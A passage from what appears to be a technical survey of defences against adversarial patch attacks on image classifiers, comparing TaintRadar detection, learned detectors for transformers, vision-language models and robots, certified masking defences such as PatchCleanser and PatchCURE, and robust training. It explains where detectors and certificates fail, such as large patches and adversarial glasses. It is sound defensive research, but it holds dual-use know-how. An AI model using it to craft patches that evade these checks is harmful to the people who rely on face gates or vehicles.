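In an attacked image, the same small patch suppresses all of these labels, so the masks overlap across most of the patch. In a clean image, different parts of the object count against different labels. For example, a cat's ears may count against one animal and its tail against another, so the masks have little in common. TaintRadar covers the area the masks share, runs the network a third time and raises an alarm if the originally predicted label has fallen more than a set number of places, $\Delta R$.

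### A small example with three labels

Take an invented network with six labels, whose last convolutional layer divides the image into 4 by 4 squares, from A1 at the top left to D4 at the bottom right. A photograph shows a banana in row B and a toaster patch on squares C3, C4, D3 and D4. The network outputs "toaster". TaintRadar's first heatmap covers the patch and a bit of the table, and covering this region changes the logits as follows:

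| Label | Logit before | Logit after | Change | Squares that count against the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toaster | 9 | 2 | −7 | |
| banana | 4 | 8 | +4 | C3, C4, D3, D4 |
| lemon | 2 | 5 | +3 | C4, D3, D4 |
| notebook | 1 | 3.5 | +2.5 | B4, C4, D3, D4 |
| cup | 2.5 | 3 | +0.5 | |
| spoon | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | |

With $K = 3$, TaintRadar makes masks for "banana", "lemon" and "notebook". All three masks contain squares C4, D3 and D4, which make up most of the patch. After TaintRadar covers only those squares, "toaster" drops below all three labels, from first place to fourth. If $\Delta R$ is 2, this fall of three places triggers the alarm.

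Without the patch, the network outputs "banana", and the first heatmap from the same procedure covers all of row B. Covering that row might drop "banana" to fifth place, so the simplest detector would raise a false alarm. But the labels that rise most might be "lemon", "spoon" and "cup", with squares B1 and B2 counting against "lemon", B2 and B3 against "spoon", and B2 and B4 against "cup". Only B2 would then appear in all three masks, so TaintRadar would cover just that square, "banana" would stay in first place, and there would be no alarm.

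### Setting the thresholds from clean images

An owner has to choose $K$ and $\Delta R$ before using the method. Li and colleagues ran TaintRadar with different combinations on 200 clean ImageNet photographs and recorded how often it raised false alarms. A larger $K$ reduces false alarms because a point has to appear in more masks, which makes the common area smaller. A larger $\Delta R$ also reduces them because the label has to fall further.

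Several combinations of $K$ and $\Delta R$ can therefore produce the same FPR. The owner chooses an acceptable rate, such as 6%, then picks the combination with the smallest $\Delta R$ that meets it without making $K$ too large. For VGG16 on ImageNet, this gave $K = 9$ and $\Delta R = 2$. On 400 other clean images, the FPR was 6.25%, close to the intended rate. A face recognizer needed 13 for both.

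This calibration uses no attacked images, which supports the claim that the method requires no knowledge of the attack. However, the owner can use clean images only to find where the FPR stops falling as $K$ grows, not where the common area becomes too small to include enough of a real patch. The owner therefore has to assume that any $K$ up to the point where the FPR levels off is safe. This assumption was reasonable in the experiments, at least for patches on ImageNet.

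### Patches on ImageNet

To test the method, Li and colleagues took 400 images that VGG16 had classified correctly and added patches that made it output "toaster". They varied the patch's size, its position, and the number of images used to make it. They also made some patches at a single size and others at several sizes, because patches made at several sizes are more robust to changes in viewing distance.

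The table gives the results for single-size patches, all in percent. The sizes are presumably fractions of the image's width. TPR covers only the images in which the patch fooled the network.

| Patch position and size | Attack success, 1-image patch | SentiNet TPR, 1-image patch | TaintRadar TPR, 1-image patch | SentiNet TPR, 16-image patch | TaintRadar TPR, 16-image patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
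| Corner, 0.2 | 37.75 | 50.33 | 97.96 | 87.93 | 98.25 |
| Corner, 0.3 | 97.50 | 81.28 | 97.95 | 100.00 | 97.94 |
| Corner, 0.4 | 100.00 | 57.25 | 91.50 | 99.75 | 97.25 |
| Random, 0.2 | 58.50 | 29.91 | 95.26 | 56.49 | 95.45 |
| Random, 0.3 | 98.75 | 58.99 | 95.19 | 88.92 | 95.10 |
| Random, 0.4 | 100.00 | 34.75 | 88.25 | unclear | unclear |

The two unclear cells seem to be misprints, because the figure published for TaintRadar also appears for SentiNet elsewhere in the same results.

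SentiNet matched or slightly beat TaintRadar on the larger, nearly universal corner patches made from 16 images. Against patches made from one image, SentiNet missed about 19% to 70% of the attacks, while TaintRadar's results changed little. So comparing the prediction before and after covering the region seems to solve the problem with partial attacks, at least in ordinary scenes.

The weaker results came mostly from patches made at several sizes. At size 0.2 and a random position, TaintRadar caught 79.03% of the one-image patches and 81.63% of the 16-image ones. Li and colleagues point out that only about 50 to 60 attacks succeeded in each case at this size, so these rates are imprecise. But small samples can't explain the similar rates at size 0.4, where nearly all the attacks succeeded: 82.10% for one-image patches and 80.76% for 16-image ones.

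A more plausible explanation is that a large patch in a random place often hides the main object. If the patch covers the banana, removing the patch doesn't restore the banana, and no other label is likely to overtake "toaster". Li and colleagues similarly attribute the lower rates at random positions to lost information about the object.

They summarize these results as a TPR of more than 93%. That holds on average, with a mean of 93.2% across the 35 combinations with readable figures, but 11 of them are below 93%. Halving the permitted FPR from 6% to 3% lowered the TPR by no more than four percentage points.

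The method also worked despite some changes in the shape and number of patches. It flagged 92.31% of successful star-shaped patches, 90.5% of lightning-shaped ones, 91.5% of images with two patches, and most frames of a video of a printed patch.

### Glasses on faces

Adversarial glasses were harder for TaintRadar. The digital test used VGG-Face, a network that recognizes 2,622 celebrities. Li and colleagues took 50 photographs of each of 20 people and made glasses that caused the network to identify the wearer as A.J. Buckley. TaintRadar caught about 718 of the 978 successful attacks (73.42%), while SentiNet caught seven. TaintRadar also wrongly flagged 5.50% of 200 other clean photographs.

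Faces are difficult because they fill most of the picture and every label is a different person's face. The masks for different labels therefore overlap more in clean face images than in ordinary scenes, which is probably why calibration produced higher thresholds. The glasses also cover the eyes, one of the areas this network relies on most. TaintRadar can't restore the eyes when it covers the glasses, so the network has less evidence for recovering the wearer's own label.

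To test printed glasses, the researchers trained a smaller recognizer on 140 celebrities and three of themselves, then filmed each of the three wearing glasses made for that person. One person's glasses fooled the network in about 5% of the frames, and the other two pairs fooled it in 94% and 85%. TaintRadar detected 79.78% of the frames in which an attack succeeded, with rates between 68% and 81% for the three wearers.

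The detector did slightly better on film than on digital files. The difference probably has more to do with the network than with the printing, since the researchers say the critical regions in VGG-Face were larger and harder to handle. They report no false positive rate for the filmed test, and three wearers are too few to show how well the detector would work at a real entrance. Still, no detector before TaintRadar had caught many attacks of this kind.

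### What the method needs

Besides the gradients mentioned earlier, TaintRadar needs the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer. SentiNet needs similar access to make its heatmaps.

TaintRadar depends on a convolutional layer, which restricts the networks it can protect. Vision transformers have no such layer, so someone would first have to find a substitute for the heatmaps. Li and colleagues tested only networks from the VGG family.

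The method can't find stickers on very small images of traffic signs because its heatmap is too coarse. In VGG16, the last convolutional layer divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of squares, each 16 pixels wide. On a 32 by 32 pixel traffic-sign image, a square that wide would cover a quarter of the picture, so the heatmap could not isolate a sticker of a few pixels. SentiNet's weaker results on road signs had a similar cause, although its images were larger.

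Having few labels could be another limitation. The networks in these tests had 143, 1,000 and 2,622 labels, so a label could fall many ranks. In a recognizer for ten people, like the one Wu and colleagues hardened, a label can fall at most nine ranks, so the detector could never raise an alarm at the face setting of $\Delta R = 13$. The owner could calibrate smaller values, but it is unknown whether the rank would still separate attacked images from clean ones.

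### Detectors that learn from known patches

Some later detectors look only at the image, so they need no access to the guarded model. However, somebody usually has to supply them with examples of attacks.

Kumar and Agarwal trained such a detector and measured how much it depends on its training examples. They pasted each of ten patches from the ImageNet-Patch benchmark into 4,000 photographs, making 40,000 attacked images. Their classifier learned to separate these from clean images using features from either VGG16 or a vision transformer. The feature network can be separate from the protected model, so a customer who rents a classifier could also use this kind of detector.

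When the test images contained the same patch as the training images, the detector using VGG16 features was 99.3% accurate on photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and 99.0% accurate on ImageNet. The researchers warn that such high accuracy can create "a false sense of security", because nobody can predict what patches attackers will use next.

They therefore repeated the experiment with one patch for training and the other nine for testing, and averaged the results over all ten choices of training patch. The best combination, vision transformer features with a linear classifier, had an accuracy of 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Accuracy depended on the training patch, and the best one gave averages of about 85% and 82–84%, respectively. Adding ordinary image noise to the test images reduced accuracy by another 5 to 6 points.

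A detector trained on all ten patches might generalize better than one trained on a single patch, so these results could be pessimistic. But the benchmark's makers optimized all ten patches against the same three networks, so a patch made in a different way might be harder to recognize than the "unseen" ones in this test. Either way, the results support Chou and colleagues' objection to lists of known attacks. The results are hard to compare with TaintRadar's TPR because they are accuracies, which combine missed attacks and false alarms in one number.

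*Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained classifier with a vision-language model, which can answer written questions about images. The defender builds a database of known patches and pictures that contain them. To check a new image, the system divides it into a grid, converts each cell into a list of numbers that describes its content, and retrieves the most similar entries from the database. It then gives these examples to the model and asks whether the new image contains an adversarial patch.

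The system needs no training, and adding a new kind of attack takes only a new database entry. But the large general-purpose model it uses did not recognize patches well without examples. The researchers tested the system on APRICOT, a collection of photographs of real printed patches. With patches of 25 by 25 pixels, the best of their four models had an accuracy of 56% without examples, 83% with two and 94% with four. A simpler version with no vision-language model, which only compared images with the database, reached 57%.

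Every photograph in APRICOT contains a patch, so a system that always answered "yes" would score 100%, and false alarms are hard to judge from these figures. Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a representative database. The system may also run a model with 72 billion parameters on every image, and they list speed as an area for further work.

### Detectors for transformers and vision-language models

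A vision transformer turns each tile of the image into a list of numbers called a token. A patch lies on only a few tiles, so it should leave traces in a few tokens. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, look for tokens that differ from what is normal at their position. They convert each token into a probability distribution $p$ with a softmax and compare it with the average distribution $q$ at the same position in clean images:

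$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. The result, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The defender chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold from clean images, much as in TaintRadar. The method needs no training or attack examples, but the owner must be able to read and change the model's tokens.

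STRAP-ViT then alters the suspicious tokens with randomly chosen operations instead of raising an alarm. The researchers found that disrupting half of a patch was usually enough, which meant altering two to eight tokens, or about 1% to 4% of the image. They report that accuracy under attack stayed within 2 to 3% of clean accuracy on two transformers. The detection step could presumably be used alone to raise an alarm, although a threshold that works well for repair might not be strict enough for that.

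Other detectors for these models do require training. *Protego: Detecting Adversarial Examples for Vision Transformers via Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025) trains a detector on the token that the transformer uses for its prediction. Its AUC was above 0.95 against six common attacks. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result is strong, but it concerns adversarial examples in general and doesn't establish how well the method finds patches.

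The same caution applies to *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). The method leaves the vision-language model unchanged and records how strongly an image matches a set of general text prompts, and how stable those matches are when the image changes slightly. A small classifier learns which patterns of responses are suspicious. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that the classifier performs well on attacks absent from its training, though less well than on attacks included in it.

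Researchers have also begun to protect robots whose models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of one such model to recognize when an adversarial patch was in view. Across ten kinds of robot task, it flagged 82% to 85% of the moments when a patch was present, with an FPR below 1%. They made only one patch per model and left tests on unseen attacks to future work, so Kumar and Agarwal's warning about familiar patches applies here too.

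The robot can't simply stop when the classifier detects a patch, so the system weakens an internal feature associated with patches and lets it continue. Without any attack, the robot completed 54.4% of its tasks. When the patch appeared ten times per attempt, it completed 26.0% without the defence and 32.4% with it. With perfect detection, in which the system always knew when the patch was present, it completed 29.2%. The difference between the two defended results could be due to chance, but both are far below 54.4%. Better detection would therefore not have helped much here, which supports Wu and colleagues' objection that a defender still needs a good response after detecting an attack.

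## Defences that mask parts of the input

A third option, besides retraining the model or raising an alarm, is to recover the correct label at inference time. Masking defences cover part of the image, classify the rest, and repeat with the cover in other places. If one cover hides the whole patch, the classifier's input contains nothing from the attacker.

However, the defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they can't tell which result to trust. *PatchCleanser* solves this with a second round of masks. For many images, it can also prove that no patch up to a chosen size will change the answer, even if the attacker knows the network's weights and every detail of the defence.

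### Covering every possible position

The defender first estimates the largest patch that an attacker might use. The mask set must then have one property: wherever a patch of that size lies, at least one mask covers it completely. Moving a mask one pixel at a time would achieve this, but would take about 40,000 masks for an ordinary ImageNet picture. PatchCleanser makes the masks larger than the patch so that it can move them in bigger steps. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch of width $p$ and $k$ mask positions, the step $s$ and the mask width $m$ are

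$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six positions, the step is 33 pixels and the mask is 64 pixels wide. The leftmost mask covers pixels 0 to 63. A patch that extends past it must start at pixel 33 or later, where the next mask begins, so some mask always covers the whole patch. Six positions in each direction give 36 masks, the default number. Each one hides about 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch. Using fewer masks would save time, but each would have to be larger and would hide more of the object.

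### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser then works as follows:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks on its own and classify the 36 resulting images. If they all receive the same label, return it.
2. Otherwise, note the most common label and list the masks that gave a different one.
3. Take a mask from the list, leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the results are the same, return that label. If not, drop the mask and try the next one on the list.
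4. If no mask on the list passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose the toaster patch lies beside a banana, and 34 of the masked images are classified as "toaster". One other mask covers the whole patch and gives "banana", while another covers half of it and gives "lamp". When PatchCleanser adds more masks to the "lamp" image, one of them covers the patch and the label changes to "banana", so PatchCleanser rejects "lamp". The "banana" image keeps its label under all the added masks because its first mask already covers the patch, so PatchCleanser returns "banana".

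Step 1 takes 36 runs of the network, and each disagreeing mask can add 36 more, so this example takes up to 108 runs. If all 36 masks gave different labels, there could be 1,296 runs. Clean photographs usually need only the first 36. In the paper's tests on ImageNet, a vision transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per image on its own and 672 milliseconds with PatchCleanser, or about 40 times as long.

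The paper also describes a way to settle disagreements with less computation. It takes two masks that lead to different labels, applies both at once, and eliminates one of them according to the resulting label. This method needs at most 71 runs and certifies the same images, but it is slightly less accurate on clean ones.

### Why the correct label survives

The proof rests on a condition that the defender can check on a clean image $x$ with the correct label $y$:

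$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all masks } m_0, m_1$$

$F$ is the network, and $\odot\, m$ means blanking out the pixels under mask $m$. In words, the network must be right under every pair of masks. A pair may contain the same mask twice, so the network must also be right under each mask alone.

If this condition holds, PatchCleanser returns $y$ for every version of the image with a patch of the allowed size. A mask over the whole patch removes every pixel the attacker changed, so the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask. The network labels that masked image $y$, so the initial 36 results can't all be the same wrong label. A wrong label can't pass the test in step 3 either, because one of the added masks covers the patch, and the network classifies the clean image correctly under that mask and the first one together.

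In the remaining case, a wrong label is the most common one. The mask over the patch is then on the list from step 2. Adding any second mask to it produces a clean image under two masks, so every result is $y$, and PatchCleanser returns $y$ in step 3, before it can return the wrong label in step 4.

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that meet this condition. No attack within the limits can push accuracy on the test set below that share. With a vision transformer and patches covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network.

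Actual attacks usually do less damage than the certificate allows for. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, the stronger of two attacks reduced the undefended transformer's accuracy to 0%, while PatchCleanser still labelled 69.9% correctly, compared with a certified accuracy of 63.6% on the same images. The researchers computed the patches against the undefended network, so an attack aimed at the masking procedure might have brought accuracy closer to the certified limit.

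### How much an unchanged model can do

Masking requires no access to the network's internals, and the proof holds for any classifier. But the certified accuracy depends on how well the classifier handles images with missing pieces, and the 62.1% result comes from a network that the researchers had fine-tuned with Cutout, placing two blank squares of 128 by 128 pixels at random positions on each training image. The table compares certified accuracy with and without this step, for patches of 2% on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other two datasets.

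| Images | Network | Without Cutout | With Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| House numbers | Vision transformer | 18.4% | 71.7% |
| House numbers | ResNet | 0.9% | 65.3% |

PatchCleanser therefore works almost as well on a trained ImageNet transformer without further training as with it. Its CIFAR-10 results are also far above the 30.3% that Chiang's group reached with certified training, although PatchCleanser started from much larger networks pretrained on ImageNet.

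House numbers are harder because a mask can hide the part of a digit that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Traffic signs have the same problem, since one mask can cover the small symbol in the middle. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena and Verma (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs with normally trained classifiers. They then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, choosing masks over the centre more often. This raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 4.8% to 60.0%. Accuracy against actual patches made for each image was already 74.6% before this training, despite the low certified accuracy, and rose to 85.7%.

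This training is simpler than adversarial training because it requires no attacks, but it still changes the weights. A road-sign model defended by masking therefore needs retraining if its owner wants the guarantee.

### Certified detection with single masks

A defender who only needs to detect an attack can skip the second round. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) introduced this approach on small images of handwritten digits. The defence moved a 7×7-pixel mask across each image and recorded the network's output at 484 positions. Nine neighbouring positions completely cover a 5×5-pixel patch that isn't near the edge, so an attack should leave a small cluster of outputs that the attacker can't control.

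*CrossCert* (2024) states the underlying condition simply. Suppose that the network labels a clean image correctly both without a mask and with any one mask applied. If an attacker adds a patch that changes the label, the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label. The attacker therefore can't get the same wrong label under every mask, and the defender raises an alarm whenever the labels disagree.

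With the 36 masks from before, this takes 37 runs, including one without a mask. The condition is also easier to meet than PatchCleanser's. With the same transformer and 2% patches on ImageNet, the strictest version of Minority Reports certified 74.3% of images. But its clean accuracy was also only 74.3%, because it raises an alarm whenever a mask changes the label, even without an attack. That amounts to false alarms on roughly 10% of clean images that the network would have classified correctly.

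Tolerating some disagreement reduces false alarms but weakens the guarantee. *PatchCleanser* found that Minority Reports certified only about 60% of images when adjusted to a clean accuracy of about 84%. At that setting, detection offers no advantage in certified accuracy over PatchCleanser, which also recovers the label.

Most later work on certified detection still uses masks. *PatchGuard++* (2021) applies them to the network's feature map instead of the image, so the layers that need the most computation run only once, and ignores low-confidence predictions from the masked feature maps. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes almost all effective certified detectors as masking-based, and tries to extend the guarantee to images whose masked versions don't all receive the same label.

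In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim that a single round is enough to recover the correct label as well. Their masks cover every possible patch position several times (six in the main experiments). If the results disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

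This claim is doubtful because the theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover every patch, and they don't establish that the vote picks the right label. If a mask over part of the patch also happened to give the correct label, that label would appear seven times, and CertMask would return the most common label, which could be the attacker's. The promised saving is also doubtful, because by the paper's formula, the setting behind the 75.5% result needs 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser usually needs 36 runs on a clean image.

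### Trading the guarantee for speed

*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers a more convincing way to save time. It relates the long running time to the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given feature. In an ordinary vision transformer, every feature can depend on the whole image, so a small patch may corrupt all of them. The defender then has to remove the patch from the image and run the whole network again for each mask.

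With small receptive fields, a patch can reach only a few features. If each feature covers a width of $r$ pixels and neighbouring fields are $s$ pixels apart, a patch of width $p$ can corrupt at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction. The defender can run the network once and mask the corrupted features afterwards. The disadvantage is that each feature contains less information, so the network makes more mistakes even on clean images.

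PatchCURE combines the two designs by splitting a network at a chosen layer. The layers before the split have small receptive fields and run once per image. PatchCURE then applies double masking to their output, so only the remaining layers have to run repeatedly. In one version, the early layers of a transformer exchange information only within each of seven vertical or horizontal strips 32 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel patch can touch at most two strips.

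The table gives results on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image. The transformer has 12 layers. The researchers measured speed on a single workstation graphics card.

| Defence | Layers that run once | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 | 7.5 |
| PatchCURE with strips | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 | 10.3 |
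| PatchCURE with strips | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 | 21.1 |
| PatchCURE with strips | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 | 32.4 |
| PatchCURE with strips | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 | 54.3 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 0 | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 | 82.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 0 | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 | 460.6 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE processes almost as many images per second as the undefended transformer, but its clean accuracy is about five points lower. Moving the split to an earlier layer recovers most of that accuracy but barely improves the guarantee, probably because the masks must still cover two whole strips, or more than a quarter of the image. With its smaller masks, PatchCleanser achieves certified accuracy 17 points higher than the fastest PatchCURE, but it processes only about one ninetieth as many images per second.

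PatchCURE can also use single masks to raise an alarm. Its fastest detector certified 64.7% of images at 196.8 images per second. Minority Reports certified 74.3% at 2.5 images per second, and PatchGuard++ certified 49.8% at 151.1.

However, none of the fast versions works on an unchanged model. Limiting the receptive fields changes how the layers work, so Xiang and colleagues had to fine-tune the transformer on the whole ImageNet collection, with random masks over its features. Of these defences, an owner who can't retrain the model can use only the slow ones.

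### What a certificate covers

A certified accuracy of 62.1% applies to a set of test images. The correct label of a new photograph is unknown, and the photograph may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that the usual certificate can't help in this case. If a patch has changed the network's answer, the mask that covers the patch changes the answer back, so the results disagree and the check fails. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but the operator has no guarantee that the label is safe.

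MRCert certifies such photographs by using more masks. If a photograph shows no sign of an attack, MRCert requires the same label under every set of three masks. If it suspects a patch, it looks for a mask under which the label stays the same whichever three masks it adds. This worked for 35.1% of ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide, or about 0.5% of the image, while PatchCURE could certify none of them. The number of runs is a serious obstacle, since 36 masks would form 7,140 sets of three.

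The more common objection to PatchCleanser is that its guarantee holds only for the patch size and number of patches the defender planned for. If the patch is larger than every mask, some of it always remains visible. All the masked images may then receive the same wrong label, which PatchCleanser would return.

The defender can respond by planning for larger patches, since a mask that covers a large patch also covers a smaller one, but certified accuracy falls as the masks get larger. With masks for 64-pixel patches, which have four times the area of the standard ones, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.1% to 46.1%. With masks for 112-pixel patches, which cover a quarter of the image, it was 20.5%, although clean accuracy stayed above 80%. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) avoids choosing one size by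 trying masks of several sizes and comparing the results, but it too assumes that the patch covers no more than a quarter of the image.

*PatchCleanser* also certifies fewer images when it must cover other patch shapes or more than one patch. To cover every rectangle with an area of up to 1% of the image, it combined masks of six shapes and certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 68.2% for square patches alone. Against two square patches of 1% each, it used pairs of masks instead of single masks and certified 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%.

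They also point out that adversarial training requires a similar choice in advance. That is fair, but training can give some protection beyond its planned limit. Wu's face recognizer, for example, kept most of its accuracy against patches with twice the area of its training rectangles. That result is unproven, but a certificate doesn't apply at all once the patch exceeds the limit.

Masking probably works poorly against adversarial glasses. The frames cover little of the face, but a rectangle large enough to contain them would also hide both eyes. PatchCleanser's proof requires the network to recognize the person under every pair of such masks, including pairs that hide the eyes and the mouth together.

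## What robust training lets through and what detection lets through

Li and colleagues reject robust training partly because it does "not block out adversarial examples completely", but they give no figure for this. Two years earlier, Wu's group objected to detection because flagging an image doesn't tell the system what to do with it. Both objections are true, but they use different ideas of what it means to block an attack, and neither compares how much the two defences let through.

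### Right, wrong and withheld answers

Under attack, a defended system may still answer correctly, act on a wrong answer without anyone noticing, or flag the input as suspicious and withhold its answer. A robustly trained classifier with no detector always answers, so all its errors go unnoticed. An ordinary network with a detector rarely answers correctly under attack, because attacks that get past the detector have usually fooled the network as well.

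A man might wear glasses designed to make an office's face-recognition gate mistake him for an employee. If the network identifies him correctly despite the glasses, the gate stays shut. If the detector flags him, the gate also stays shut and a guard comes over. In this case, flagging him is at least as good as identifying him correctly, and perhaps better, because the guard learns that somebody tried to get in. If the detector flags an employee by mistake, the employee has to wait a minute.

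When a car's detector flags a doctored stop sign, withholding the label "speed limit" is better than acting on it, but the car still has to brake, slow down or hand control to the driver, and the detector doesn't indicate which is right. Braking would be right at this junction but could cause a crash on a motorway where somebody has put a patch on a billboard.

Some attackers only want the car to stop, causing a crash or a traffic jam. They can do this by setting off the detector, so a crude patch that every detector recognizes would suit them best, and a more sensitive detector makes the attack more reliable. The attack fails against a robustly trained network that ignores the patch. At the gate, one sticker in the camera's view could similarly keep everybody out, but so could tape over the lens, and robust training wouldn't help against tape either.

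So Wu's objection is strong for cars and fairly weak for doors. Li and colleagues partly accept it. They write that recovering the image would be desirable for autopilots and suggest filling in the covered region with a generative network, but leave this for future work.

The objection also compares perfect detection with robustness, and real robust training isn't perfect. Suppose that a withheld answer costs a fraction $h$ of what a wrong one costs. Out of 100 attacks, a hardened network gets $m$ wrong, while a detector around an ordinary network misses $u$ and flags $w$. Leaving clean images aside, the detector does less damage if

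$$u + hw < m$$

With invented figures of $m = 30$, $u = 10$ and $w = 90$, the detector is the better choice if a withheld answer does less than about 22% as much harm as a wrong one. This is surely true at the gate, but it may well be false on a fast road. If the detector misses as many attacks as the hardened network gets wrong, the hardened network is the better choice, however little harm a withheld answer does.

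### How complete is robust training?

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* publicly ranks robustly trained classifiers by how well they withstand faint changes to the whole image, using a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network had 65.87% accuracy under these attacks, while an ordinarily trained network fell from 94.78% to 0.00%.

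In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 robustly trained models in the ranking. The table shows the most robust model for each image dataset and the average over all models. CIFAR-100 uses the same tiny image format as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy, best model | Robust accuracy, best model | Robust accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
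| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

These networks also misclassify some clean images, so attacks don't account for all of the missing accuracy. Of the images that the best models classify correctly when clean, the attacks cause the models to misclassify about 20% on CIFAR-10, 21% on ImageNet and 40% on CIFAR-100. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024, so the best current methods may do better. Still, nine points of progress in about four years doesn't suggest that anyone is close to blocking such attacks completely.

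The figures also come from only one kind of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten of the CIFAR-10 networks with changes measured in three ways, and argues that the usual test, which uses only one measure, hides some of the worst failures.

Robust training makes models less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary network of the same design and found that the robust ones were 8.52 percentage points less accurate on average. That is somewhat more than the 6% of clean images that TaintRadar was set to flag. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a false alarm withholds an answer while the retrained network gives a wrong one.

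This ranking does not cover patches, so the evidence on them comes from separate papers with different tasks. Wu and colleagues tested universal patches of increasing size on traffic signs and faces. For robust training, they used rectangles covering about 5% of the image.

| Traffic-sign network | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.38% | 75.87% | 58.62% | 40.68% | 33.10% | 22.47% |
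| Trained on rectangles | 94.69% | 90.68% | 88.41% | 81.79% | 72.30% | 58.71% |

A patch of the planned size lowered the retrained network's accuracy by only 4 points, but one five times as large lowered it by 36. On faces, small patches lowered accuracy even less, but the size at which the protection would fail was hard to predict. Four versions of the training, which differed only in the rectangle's shape and how the search chose its position, gave accuracies of 57.48%, 63.23%, 81.24% and 92.19% against patches covering 20% of the face image. Tests with only small patches would have shown almost no difference between them.

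Each of these patches also had to work on many images. A patch made for a single image could probably do more harm, so more attacks are likely to get through than the table shows.

More recent results also support Li's claim. PBCAT's score against printed patches was still about 18 points below its clean score, and Saxena and Verma's retrained classifiers misclassified about one attacked sign in seven. The claim is therefore correct for patches as well as faint changes, but it is only weak support for detectors, because they don't block attacks completely either. TaintRadar missed about 7% of the successful patches on ImageNet on average, and about 27% of the digital glasses.

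### Putting both on one scale

Miss rates and robust accuracies measure different things, so a fair comparison needs a common definition of failure. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats the network and its detector as one classifier $f$ with an extra output $\bot$, which means "rejected". Its robust risk with detection is

$$R_{\text{det}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\hat{x} \in A(x)} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

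$A(x)$ is the set of all attacked versions of image $x$ that the threat model allows. Tramèr defines it as every image within a certain distance of $x$, but for adversarial glasses it could be the same photograph with any pattern inside the frames. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

The system succeeds on an image only if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every attacked version. Rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Robust accuracy with detection, $1 - R_{\text{det}}$, is the share of images on which the system succeeds. For a classifier that never rejects, it equals ordinary robust accuracy.

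Most papers on detectors don't report this number, but Tramèr gives a way to estimate it from the ones they do report:

$$R_{\text{det}} \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + R_{\text{clean}}$$

FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the network's error on clean images. The bound holds because these are the only three ways to fail, and the chance that at least one happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. We can't place a detector with only a published AUC, such as Protego, on this scale, because the AUC doesn't determine a particular pair of FPR and FNR.

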